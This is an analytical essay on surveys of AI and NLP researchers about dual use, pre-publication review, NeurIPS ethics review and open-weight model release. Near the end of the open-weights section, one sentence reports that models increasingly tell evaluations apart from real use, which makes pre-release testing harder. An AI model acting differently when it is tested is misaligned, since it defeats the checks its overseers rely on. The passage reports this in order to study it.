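### Forty-eight researchers on their own work

Kaffee and colleagues posted an open link to their survey on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. They received 256 responses and analysed only the 48 that were complete. Most people who did not finish stopped during the opening questions about themselves.

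The questionnaire defined dual use as a task's potential for intentional, harmful use besides its main purpose. Just over half of respondents (56%) thought the definition suitable, and many found it too vague. After the survey, the team narrowed it to the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. The figures below use the earlier, looser definition.

| What respondents reported | Share | Number of people that fits |
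|---|---|---|
| Dual use is somewhat or very important to their research | 77% | 37 of 48 |
| They think about it often or always | 46% | 22 of 48 |
| They feel supported by their institution in preventing misuse | 37.5% | 18 of 48 |
| They take no steps to limit misuse | 31.8% | 14 of 44 |
| They choose tasks that they think are hard to misuse | 22.7% | 10 of 44 |
| They have used their institution's support | 61% | 27 of 44 |
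| They have no access to such support | 14% | 6 of 44 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. None of the last four percentages matches a whole number of people out of 48, but all four match whole numbers out of 44. Kaffee and colleagues do not explain why these questions would have fewer answers, and the difference is too small to change any conclusion.

Of the 48 respondents, 37 found misuse important, but only 22 considered it often or always. At least 15 therefore called it important without often thinking about it. A researcher can sincerely believe that misuse matters and still spend most of her time on other problems, such as a failing experiment.

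Part of the trouble may be when researchers think about misuse. Respondents mostly considered it while developing an idea or writing a paper, and less after submitting it. But authors often don't know how well a system works, or how easily someone else could use it to do harm, until they have built it. They may decide whether to post the code and the model even later.

About two thirds of those who answered named some measure, and the other fourteen took no steps. Ten chose what to work on with misuse in mind, and one respondent favoured "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful". Some had turned down jobs or projects because they disliked how others would use their models. Others wrote about the risks in an ethics statement, took care over how people could reuse a dataset, or looked at who was funding the research.

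Some researchers limited access to what they had made, such as data and code. This is the only category that clearly amounts to withholding. It was no more common than choosing safe tasks, so at most about 10 of the 44 reported it. The number is small, but it shows that some ordinary language researchers were withholding work in 2022, with little of the publicity that GPT-2 received.

Choosing a different task is also a form of restraint, and arguably a stronger one, because the hazardous result never exists. This restraint can't be counted, since there is no paper to submit. But avoiding a topic reduces the danger only if other researchers don't take it up.

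Kaffee and colleagues contrasted the 31.8% of respondents who took no steps against misuse with the risks that respondents saw in their own field. The contrast is fair for the group as a whole, but whether it is fair to an individual depends on their work. Respondents rated how open their own tasks were to misuse on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.3 for applications of language technology, 3.8 for text generation, and 2.7 for searching and mining text. Someone who improves document search may have little to guard against, and doing nothing would then be reasonable. The published totals don't show whether the 14 respondents who took no steps did low-risk work like this or built risky systems and had not yet taken precautions.

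Institutional support was patchy. Only 18 of 48 respondents felt positive about the support they received, and about one in seven had none available. The 61% who had used some support may have received little help with misuse, because most respondents with any support had an ethics board, and such boards usually check how a project treats its participants. For example, a board can approve the consent forms for a study of phishing emails without asking whether anyone should publish the emails.

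### What 48 volunteers can support

Even a random sample of 48 would give only rough percentages, and these 48 were volunteers who had opened a questionnaire titled "Dual Use – NLP". Kaffee and colleagues thought that people interested in the topic of misuse were more likely to finish it, though at least one opponent, who commented "Please don't ruin science", also did.

This kind of bias probably makes the 77% and the 46% too high for the field as a whole, and the share who take no steps too low, because people who find the subject dull presumably think about it less often and do less about it. If a third of the people who cared enough to finish a questionnaire on misuse did nothing to prevent it, it would be odd if the rest of the field did more. This argument would fail if many of the people who do most about misuse were too busy or too wary to fill in the questionnaire.

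The survey cannot be used to estimate percentages for language researchers in general, and especially not for those in Asia, where only three respondents worked. It is better evidence of the range of things researchers do about misuse.

*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports on a small survey from October 2024, sent to a mailing list of between 400 and 500 researchers who work on programs that produce text. Of these, 23 answered. Respondents were asked how to reduce harm, without being prompted to consider withholding. Their suggestions included detectors and watermarks for machine-written text, training for users, and ethics boards that assess research proposals. One suggestion was to make as much as possible open source so that others could examine it. None of the suggestions in van Miltenburg's summary was to hold back a finding, a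 dataset or a model.

Only seven of the 23 thought that any topic otherwise within their field was ethically or legally out of bounds. Their examples included impersonation, persuasive text for manipulation and military uses. Two others saw no point in the survey's opening question, about negative effects. One called it "ridiculous" and compared the technology to a hammer or a kitchen sink, which a creative person can also use to do harm. The comparison has some force against the broad definition of dual use that van Miltenburg used. It has less against the claim in the Metasurvey, which covered only systems that people can *easily* use in harmful ways, although people could disagree widely about what counts as easy.

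### Could NeurIPS reject a paper on ethical grounds?

What researchers report about themselves can be checked against what they publish. The best record comes from the impact statements and ethics reviews that NeurIPS introduced in 2020, so it covers a wider group than language specialists. Ordinary reviewers could flag papers for the ethics advisers.

Sources disagree about whether NeurIPS could reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that it could not do so until 2021. But in the 2020 call for papers, which Ofer quotes in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers*, the organisers warned that "a submission may be rejected for ethical considerations" regardless of its scientific quality.

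The organisers also used this power. According to their account, reprinted on the computer-science blog Computational Complexity in *The Ethics Board* (2021), 22 ethics reviewers assessed 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had been flagged for ethical concerns. The organisers rejected four "because of ethical considerations" and accepted seven on conditions, such as a fuller discussion of risks or the removal of a problematic dataset.

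The confusion may come from a narrower rule. NeurIPS (2020) told authors in an FAQ that reviewers could not reject a submission solely because of its Broader Impact section. This protected authors who wrote that section badly, but not research that was itself objectionable.

The four rejections are still weak evidence about hazardous results. The blog's author said he could not tell what criteria the organisers had applied, and the organisers' examples of concerns include unfair bias through improper use of data as well as undue risk of harm. Four is also very few in a year with more than 9,000 submissions.

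NeurIPS kept its ethics review and greatly enlarged it. It reported a single rejection on ethical grounds for 2021, and by 2023 it had 396 ethics reviewers, according to Chen, Mackey and Poland in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process*. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes the review's purpose as raising the ethical awareness of authors and reviewers. Conferences in language technology adopted similar procedures. In 2021 reviewers for NAACL, the conference of the ACL's North American chapter, flagged 143 of 1,797 submissions to the main track (8%) for its ethics committee. A flag could concern any ethical question, so the 8% does not measure how many papers were dangerous.

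### What authors write about harm

In 2021 NeurIPS stopped requiring impact statements and instead encouraged them, with a focus on negative effects. Liu and colleagues found statements in 768 (33%) of the accepted papers and closely read a random sample of 231 of these statements.

Thirty-three of the 231 (14%) discussed malicious users, who might, for example, produce fake videos or spy on people. One team wrote that its work could aid the development of biochemical weapons. Authors often then described the problem as outside their control. One statement on a video method warned that others could use it "for a variety of purposes beyond our control". Other authors left the matter to whoever applied the method or to future research, or argued that their paper added nothing to the dangers its subfield already posed. Eighteen wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact.

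Of the 231 statements, only 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five (2%) reported that the authors had put one into practice. One of those five concerned a large model's energy use, so at most four reported a completed safeguard against misuse.

These shares are far below the two thirds of Kaffee and colleagues' respondents who named a measure, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Those respondents described their habits over many projects, in a survey that attracted people interested in misuse. An impact statement covers one paper, which may pose little danger, and authors had little to gain from writing the statement carefully. The statements would also miss some safeguards, since a team that kept its trained model private might not mention it, and a team that dropped a dangerous project would have no paper on it in the collection. The statements are better evidence of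 how authors talk about responsibility than of how often they withhold work.

Many authors could describe a harmful use of their own work in a sentence or two but saw nothing that they themselves ought to do about it. The concern that researchers express in surveys therefore doesn't necessarily lead to action. Such an author could easily agree that releasing an easily misused system is unethical and never think of her own paper as an example.

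Ethics reviewers seldom asked authors to remove anything from a paper. Liu and colleagues read 96 reviews of 50 papers from 2021. In 64, the reviewer recommended adding material, usually more documentation or a fuller discussion of risks. In six, the reviewer recommended removing something. Liu and colleagues describe four of these removals, and only one resembles withholding a hazardous detail, a request to delete an example attack. Another reviewer, of a paper demonstrating a privacy attack, would ideally have liked a defence to appear at the same time, and otherwise asked for a better discussion of possible protections. A third acknowledged that people could misuse a type of image generator but did not think this was a reason to reject the paper, since the danger was hardly unique to that type.

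NeurIPS had accepted most of the 50 papers. The ethics reviews of another 215 papers, which were rejected, are not public, and some of those reviewers may have asked for more drastic cuts. NeurIPS rejected only one paper on ethical grounds that year, so nearly all of the 215 must have been rejected for other reasons.

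## Do specialists in and around the leading AI companies support restraint?

In spring 2023, 50 of 51 specialists told Schuett and colleagues that companies trying to build AGI should review their research for possible harms before publishing it, and 43 of them agreed that these companies should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that doing so is safe enough. Support for review was much lower among conference authors in 2019, at 60%. But Schuett and colleagues hand-picked their specialists, many of whom studied the risks of AI for a living.

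### The 51 specialists

Seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI ran the survey, including Markus Anderljung and Noemi Dreksler, who had also worked on the 2019 survey of conference authors. The team wanted to know which safety practices already had broad support, so that companies and standards bodies could build on them. The statements were about "AGI labs", meaning OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations with the stated goal of building AGI. The team also counted Microsoft and Meta.

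To decide whom to invite, the team picked sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. It judged expertise by signs such as publications and jobs, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing.

The team invited 92 people, and 51 (55%) answered between 26 April and 8 May. Twenty-five worked at an AGI lab, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or other non-profits. Respondents could name more than one sector, and the paper's figure of 43.9% for AGI labs is a share of the 57 sectors they named. Of the respondents themselves, 49% worked at an AGI lab.

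Of the 33 respondents who let the team publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and at least five had already written about restricting the release of AI research. Irene Solaiman was the first author of OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2, and had since moved to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Jess Whittlestone had written about the conflict between openness and prudence. Shahar Avin, Allan Dafoe and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-written *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

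Three days before the survey closed, the team held an online workshop on creating and implementing good safety practices for the people it had invited to take the survey. Twenty-one attended, and the organisers reminded them to fill in the questionnaire. Some may therefore have answered soon after an hour's discussion with colleagues who shared their concerns. Because the answers were anonymous, there is no way to tell how many did so or whether the workshop affected their answers.

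### Review before publication

Respondents rated 50 statements on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, or chose "I don't know". Six of the statements are most relevant to withholding. Two of them mention an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the company's own computers.

| What AGI labs should do | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | Answers |
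|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review research for harms before publishing it | 38 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 25 | 22 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 51 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe enough | 29 | 14 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 51 |
| Give independent researchers API access to deployed models | 21 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 51 |
| Strongly consider deploying powerful models only through an API | 23 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 51 |
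| Publish the results of internal risk assessments, with exceptions | 20 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 37 |

Ninety-eight per cent of respondents agreed with the statement "Before publishing research, AGI labs should conduct an internal review to assess potential harms." Even if all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed, 54% of those invited would have supported it.

This statement requires less than the one conference authors rated in 2019, because it does not mention what should follow the review. A company could assess the harms, write them down, publish everything and still comply. The 98% therefore measures support for assessing harms. It is unknown how many of the 50 would want a company to withhold anything afterwards.

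In another respect, the statement is closer to the question of hazardous results, because it refers to harms, while the 2019 definition covered all ethical implications. Schuett and colleagues wrote it with misuse in mind, giving the example of research on drug-discovery models, which someone could use to design biochemical weapons.

The 98% is also less striking beside the other answers. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and only 4.5% of all 2,285 ratings were disagreements. Six other statements reached 98%, including those on testing models for dangerous capabilities and on outside audits. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the statements' abstract wording raised agreement, since a respondent who approves of an idea may well object to a particular way of carrying it out. Because most respondents agreed with nearly every statement, the differences between statements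 are more informative than the percentages themselves.

### Open-sourcing powerful models

The statement that AGI labs should not open-source any powerful model "unless they can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe to do so" drew more opposition. Forty-three people agreed (84%), seven disagreed (14%), one was neutral and nobody chose "I don't know". No other statement had more opponents, and it ranked 37th of the 50 by average score. But 29 people strongly agreed with it, more than strongly agreed with deploying models in stages, which only two opposed. The specialists were evidently more divided about open-sourcing than about slowing a release down.

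Some of the seven may have disagreed because they think a company should never open-source a powerful model, whereas the statement allows it in some cases. That seems less likely than that they favored openness, but the team did not ask for reasons. The team first titled the item "No open-sourcing" and changed this to "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the paper to avoid misconceptions. If respondents saw the original title, it may have led a few of them to disagree.

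Much depends on the condition, but the statement does not define "powerful" or "sufficiently safe", or specify who would judge the demonstration. Suppose a company has a model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. One respondent might be satisfied if the company's own testers tried for a week and failed to break into a network with it. Another might want an outside team to retrain the model for attack and spend three months trying. Both could have ticked "strongly agree" and still disagreed about whether to release the model.

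The 43 did agree on who should have to justify the decision. The 2023 statement puts the burden on the company that wants to release a model. In 2019, by contrast, over half of the conference authors who rated trained models thought that a researcher needs at least a very strong reason to withhold one. A researcher can hold both views if she has ordinary models in mind for the 2019 view and the most powerful ones for the 2023 view.

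The other answers do not suggest that respondents favored secrecy. Just 39 of the 51 agreed that labs should strongly consider deploying powerful models only through an API, even though this demand was weaker than the rest. Forty-three wanted independent researchers to have access to deployed models. Of the 37 who rated the optional statement on internal risk assessments, 32 wanted labs to publish the results, unless that would unduly reveal proprietary information or itself create a significant risk. Forty-nine of the 51 agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses to the appropriate government bodies and to other labs, which would let labs share dangerous information without publishing it.

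### Specialists and conference authors

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaned strongly towards people with a record of work relevant to AGI safety and governance. It probably also leaned towards people they knew. A machine learning researcher who thinks that AGI is a fantasy is unlikely to have such a record, so the selection excluded many probable opponents. A conference's author list, by contrast, contains believers, sceptics and many people who have never thought about the matter.

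The questions also differed in which organizations they covered. The 2019 statement covered firms, governments and universities, so a conference author who agreed with it was accepting a policy for her own workplace. The 2023 statements covered only a handful of rich companies, so respondents at think tanks and universities could agree without accepting any restriction on their own work.

The 25 respondents who worked at AGI labs gave the two main statements much the same scores as everyone else, even though the statements described what their own employers should do. Their answers are more interesting than the rest because these companies decide whether to release the most capable models. But the survey team took some of its 50 statements from what individual labs already did, so part of the agreement may have been approval of existing practice.

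The survey is good evidence that by 2023 AI risk specialists, inside and outside the companies, regarded harm review and conditional release as normal good practice. It is very poor evidence about machine learning researchers as a whole, because results from 51 people chosen in this way cannot be generalised to the tens of thousands who publish, whatever the response rate.

### Surveys since 2023

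Few later surveys have asked AI researchers about releasing models. The largest is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), and its results point the other way. The team, from University College London, emailed a random sample of 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and about 5.3% finished it.

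Most respondents agreed with the statement "Advanced AI models should be open-source". The statement includes no condition about safety, and the team deliberately did not define "open source" because people dispute what it means for AI. Some respondents may have pictured a company publishing its weights, and others the training data and code as well, which few companies release for their most capable models.

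The team asked the same people what one thing about AI worried them most and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9%. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and 3.9% named the concentration of power in a few hands. Many respondents must have wanted advanced models to be open while worrying mainly about something other than openness, but the article does not report how the answers to the two questions overlap.

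A majority also thought that industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Some may therefore have supported open models as a way for universities to keep up. Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations.

The 2023 and 2024 results come from different groups answering different questions, so they need not contradict each other. A researcher could want advanced models to be open as a rule and still accept that a company should first show that a particularly powerful one is safe. No published survey has asked ordinary AI researchers about that condition, so nobody knows how many of the 2024 majority would accept it.

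Other surveys of this period measured how worried researchers are without asking what they would restrict. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated. None of the nine statements he asked them about concerned publishing a finding or releasing a model. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe surveys of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and 2,352 AI scientists, and a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts. The results they mention concern the prospects of AGI, perceived risks and benefits, and regulation.

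There seems to be no survey from these years on how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private, or on whom a company should tell when it finds a dangerous capability. A question about thresholds would be hard to write because the field has not settled on any. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. One company can therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

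### The dispute over open weights

The surveys did not ask people why they favoured or opposed open release, so their reasons have to be found in other sources. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) cites a 2023 statement on the subject by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, among the sources for the view that public weights help research, competition and transparency.

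Perhaps the best of these arguments is that open weights allow outside scrutiny. A company has an interest in describing its own model as safe. Other researchers who have the weights can check that claim, look for biases and hidden faults, and study how the model works internally. Some of this is impossible through an API. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that testers can attack an open model with the same tools that criminals would use.

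Reproducibility is a related reason. If a company changes or retires a model behind an API, nobody can repeat an experiment that used the old version, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. Tse and colleagues concede, however, that repeating the training requires the data and the code as well as the weights.

Others fear that a few companies will control the technology. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that AI "Centralizes power in the hands of a few corporate actors". Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending its records elsewhere, and let speakers of a small language adapt a model that no large company would improve for them. Leaving the decision to developers is also awkward, because a company that judges its model too dangerous to publish can still sell access to it. A rule requiring proof of safety favours companies that can afford to produce it.

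The case for restriction starts from the fact that an open release is permanent. A company can fix a fault in a model behind an API for every user, block an abusive customer or switch the model off, but it can do none of this after an open release. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and then pass on the altered copy. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt the model for a harmless purpose. A licence that forbids certain uses may not help much. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used despite a ban in the licence.

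*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that releasing the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. For example, releasing a model with the knowledge of an expert virologist could enable people without expertise to engineer catastrophic weapons. This argument covers a narrow class of models, and the paper grants that open weights bring clear benefits, including for safety research.

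Supporters of openness often accept some limit of this kind. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes models openly. They say developers should set warning levels more conservatively for open releases than for closed ones, because a developer cannot intervene after an open release. They also point out that the largest models need a lot of computing power to run and adapt, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

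Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to compare a release with. According to the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, experts broadly agree that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning how much a release changes a danger compared with closed models and other existing technologies. If an equally capable model is already available for download, releasing another adds little risk. This measure is sensible for a single decision but can mislead over a series. If four companies in turn release models, each slightly more useful to criminals than the last, each company can truthfully claim to have added only a little risk, although the four releases together may add a lot.

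The value of waiting is also uncertain. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If that gap holds, a company that withholds its weights mostly delays the day when anyone can download a similar model. A year's delay could be very useful if software makers spent it fixing the vulnerabilities the model can find, but much less useful against a danger for which nobody is preparing a defence.

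Özcan and colleagues note that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models has not happened, and warn against taking this as evidence of safety. They are right that it is weak evidence, since developers cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. But because such misuse has not happened, the argument for restricting the most powerful models rests largely on predictions about what they will be able to do.

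Those predictions depend on tests, as does the condition that 43 of the 51 specialists accepted in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, found that it has become harder to test models reliably before release, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after failing to rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that publishes its models' weights can't rely on such safeguards, because the people they are meant to stop can remove them.

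## Do views differ between academia and industry, or with seniority?

The surveys suggest that researchers in industry care at most slightly less about open publication than academics do, even though their employers profit from work that rivals cannot copy. In 2019, researchers in industry gave slightly lower scores to sharing code, data and trained models. In 2023, specialists at AI companies supported restraint about as strongly as specialists elsewhere. In 2019, the region where researchers had studied made more difference than their employer did. There is almost no evidence about seniority, because none of the four papers breaks down answers on restraint by career stage.

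### Workplace in the 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues looked up online where their respondents worked and published separate sharing scores for those in academia and those in industry, on the same scale from 0 to 5. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages and standard errors.

| Part of the project | Academia | Industry | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
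| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 4.80 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Results | 4.63 | 4.65 | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.47 | 4.53 | −0.06 | −0.4 |
| Algorithm | 4.35 | 4.06 | 0.29 | 1.6 |
| Code | 3.77 | 3.61 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| Training data | 3.60 | 3.28 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Trained model | 3.54 | 3.05 | 0.49 | 2.1 |

The team reported no significant differences between academia and industry, yet the gap for trained models looks real if one tests it alone. The standard error of an average measures how much that average would typically vary from one sample to the next. It is 0.12 for the 107 academics who rated trained models and 0.20 for the 42 people in industry. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

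$$\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.20^2} \approx 0.23$$

The gap of 0.49 is therefore 2.1 standard errors. If the two groups really agreed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3.6% of the time, which is below the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

But the table contains seven gaps, and each is another opportunity for chance to mislead. Suppose academia and industry agreed about all seven parts. The probability that at least one gap would still pass the 5% test is roughly

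$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.30$$

When no real differences exist, a reader who tests only the widest gap will still find a statistically significant difference far more than 5% of the time.

The Holm method, which the team used in its regression tables, corrects for this. It requires the strongest result to have a p-value no higher than 5% divided by the number of tests, or about 0.7% for seven tests. If the strongest result fails, the others fail too. The gap for trained models has a p-value of 3.6%, so it clearly fails.

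A non-significant test result doesn't prove that academia and industry agree. Industry respondents gave lower scores to all three parts that others need to rerun or use the work (code, data and models), by about a third of a point on average, while the two groups scored descriptions and results almost identically. As a single comparison, that average gap would be nearly three standard errors wide, or somewhat less after allowing for people who rated more than one of the three. However, grouping the parts after seeing the scores can produce a pattern by chance. A small real difference is plausible, but it would not mean that industry respondents favor secrecy, since their average score for trained models was 3.05, almost exactly the score for "researchers are encouraged to share".

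The groups also overlap. Of all respondents, 80% worked in academia and 35% in industry, so at least 15% worked in both. Among those who rated trained models, the two groups add up to 149, although only 143 people answered. A professor who spends one day a week at a company adds the same score to both averages, which makes academia and industry look more alike than they would if everyone had a single employer.

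Zhang and colleagues published no breakdown by workplace for the question closest to withholding, which was whether institutions should practise pre-publication review. The 2019 comparison between academia and industry therefore covers only how openly researchers should share ordinary work.

### Where respondents had studied

The widest gap in the sharing scores is between regions. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia averaged 4.04 for trained models, compared with 3.29 for Europe and 3.16 for North America. The 0.88 gap between Asia and North America is almost twice the gap between workplaces. It is about 3.8 standard errors wide, and a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 samples. It would remain significant after a Holm correction for all 35 comparisons the published table allows between regions, workplaces, and the United States and China.

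People with Asian degrees gave results, descriptions and the algorithm much the same scores as North American graduates did, so their higher scores for code (3.92 against 3.40) and especially for models don't simply reflect a preference for the top of the scale. North American and European graduates insisted least on trained models, whereas Asian graduates insisted least on training data.

Respondents with Chinese first degrees do not account for the difference. These 18 people averaged 3.67 for trained models, so the other 27 in the Asian group must have averaged about 4.3. The result is also weak evidence about Asian universities or companies, because most people in the Asian group were working in North America or Europe. Although 39% of respondents had a first degree from Asia, only 12% worked there.

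The survey did not collect respondents' reasons. One guess is that people who began their careers where computing power was scarce place more value on models they could not have trained themselves. The groups are small, with 45 people from Asia and 34 from North America, and nobody has repeated the comparison for hazardous models.

### Interest in AI safety

Interest in AI safety is the only personal characteristic that Zhang and colleagues reported testing as a predictor of support for pre-publication review. Familiarity with safety research and the priority people gave it each predicted support. The two associations are nearly independent, since neither coefficient shrinks noticeably when the model includes both.

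Suppose two researchers know equally much about safety research, but one thinks it should have "more" priority than today and the other "about the same". If the coefficients refer to steps on each scale, as seems likely, the model predicts that the first will score about a quarter of a point higher on support for review, on a scale that spans four points. That difference is enough to shift a group's answers, but far too small to predict whether a given researcher supports review.

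Michael and colleagues found a cluster of opinions among language researchers that linked concern about AGI to the claim that releasing easily misused systems is unethical, but it accounted for only 5.5% of the variation in answers. Of all the questions outside the ethics section, the one most closely linked to this claim was whether the field should take more from neighbouring sciences such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science (a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Support for restraint seems to have come from more than one group. A researcher may distrust a system because she fears what much more capable ones could do, or because she has studied how people use language to deceive and exclude one another.

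### Specialists inside and outside the companies

In their 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues compared specialists at AGI labs with those in academia and in civil society (think tanks and other non-profits). Scores run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The three groups' average scores on the six statements most closely related to withholding were as follows.

| What AGI labs should do | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
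|---|---|---|---|
| Review research for harms before publishing it | 1.68 | 1.82 | 1.45 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe enough | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| Strongly consider deploying powerful models only through an API | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| Give independent researchers API access to deployed models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
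| Publish the results of internal risk assessments, with exceptions | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

None of the gaps between groups reaches two standard errors, and the team found no significant difference between sectors on any of its 50 statements. The direction of the gaps is still mildly surprising, because company respondents were the least supportive of keeping models behind an API and the most supportive of letting outsiders examine them and of publishing risk assessments. This weak evidence doesn't suggest that company staff were using safety as an excuse for secrecy.

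They agreed less strongly than the others with some statements that would constrain their employers in other ways. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They averaged 0.5 on notifying governments before deploying a powerful model, compared with 1.5 for academics. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and among 50 statements a few such gaps would appear by chance.

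The paper reports that company respondents agreed more strongly overall, averaging 1.54 across all statements, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The team used a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every answer from one group with every answer from the other and counts how often one group's answer is higher. With 25 company respondents and 13 academics, there are only 325 pairs of people, but the reported count is 325,295, so the test must have compared individual ratings. Each person gave dozens of ratings, and a person who likes one safety practice tends to like others. Treating these ratings as though they came from separate people makes the difference between groups look much more certain than it is.

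The averages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's table of individual statements, where academics scored above 1.16 on 41 of the 50. Averaging the whole table gives about 1.4 for both company and academic respondents, and 1.3 for civil society. The number of academics is 11 in the table and 13 in the text, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the safest reading is that the three groups held similar views.

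### Seniority

Neither the journal article nor the preprint by Zhang and colleagues breaks down answers to the publication questions by career stage. The data would have allowed it, since a third of respondents were doctoral students and the team also collected graduation years and citation counts.

In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 41% of respondents were faculty or senior managers, 23% were junior professionals (including postdoctoral researchers), and 33% were doctoral students. But the paper by Michael and colleagues reports responses to the claim about easily misused systems only by gender, and refers readers to the survey's website for fuller breakdowns.

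The paper lists the ten strongest correlations between respondents' personal characteristics and their answers. The weakest of the ten is 0.19, and the list contains neither a measure of seniority nor the claim about misuse, so any correlation between the two was no stronger than 0.19. This is a loose limit, because the 21-point gap between women and men on the same claim is not on the list either. A gap of about 20 points between professors and students, or between academia and industry, could also have been left off.

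Academia and industry did differ on other questions in that survey. In academia, 82% thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% in industry. Academics were also more likely to want the field to draw on neighbouring sciences (85% against 68%).

The paper comes closest to a finding on seniority and restraint with a cluster of opinions that the team labelled "Jaded Empiricism". People with 21 or more publications tended to fall into this cluster, as did those who denied that it is inherently unethical to build systems that predict people's emotions, gender identity or sexual orientation, and those who thought most research in the field was scientifically dubious. This may mean that experienced authors are slower to rule out a line of work on ethical grounds. But the cluster accounted for only 4% of the variation in answers, and some authors with many publications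 are still junior.

The dual-use survey by Kaffee and colleagues is too small to show whether views differ between academia and industry. Thirty of its 48 respondents worked in academia, and a percentage based on the other 18 would have a margin of error of up to 23 points.

Seniority could plausibly affect views in either direction. A student who needs three papers to find a job loses more from a delayed paper than a professor with a hundred. But the professor may have spent decades in a field where publishing everything was the norm, while her students may have started out amid the debate over releasing GPT-2. A difference would matter in practice because the review that respondents rated in 2019 includes the lead and senior authors, who are often a student and her supervisor. If they disagree, the supervisor usually has more say, even though the student may have more at stake.

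### Commercial and safety reasons for withholding

Even a clear gap between academia and industry would be hard to interpret, because companies also withhold work to protect their business. Two company researchers might both answer that sharing a trained model is "completely up to the researchers", one thinking of a translation model that cost her employer millions to train and the other of a model that writes working malicious software. Both answers would have scored 1 on the 2019 questionnaire.

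Other answers from 2019 give conflicting clues about the reason for the gap between academia and industry. The gap was widest for trained models and training data, which companies pay a great deal for. It was narrower for code, although code can be just as useful to a criminal. This pattern fits a commercial motive better than fear of misuse, as does the finding that people who gave AI safety higher priority did not want less sharing.

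Yet industry respondents seemed at least as worried about harmful uses as academics. The two groups opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons about equally, with averages of −1.29 and −1.31 on a scale from −2 to 2. Industry respondents were more opposed to research on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (−0.54 against −0.19). They also rated data privacy as more important to manage (2.71 against 2.50 out of 3), which might explain some of their reluctance to insist on sharing training data. These gaps come from many comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

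When a company refuses to release code on legal, security or competitive grounds, as Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet described, an author who works there may never learn which of these was the reason. "Security" is also ambiguous, since it could mean protecting the public from a dangerous tool or protecting the company's systems from intruders.

Survey questions can also combine commercial and safety motives for withholding. Specialists who agreed in 2023 that AGI labs should publish their internal risk assessments were agreeing to a statement with both a commercial and a safety exception, and nobody asked for their reasons.

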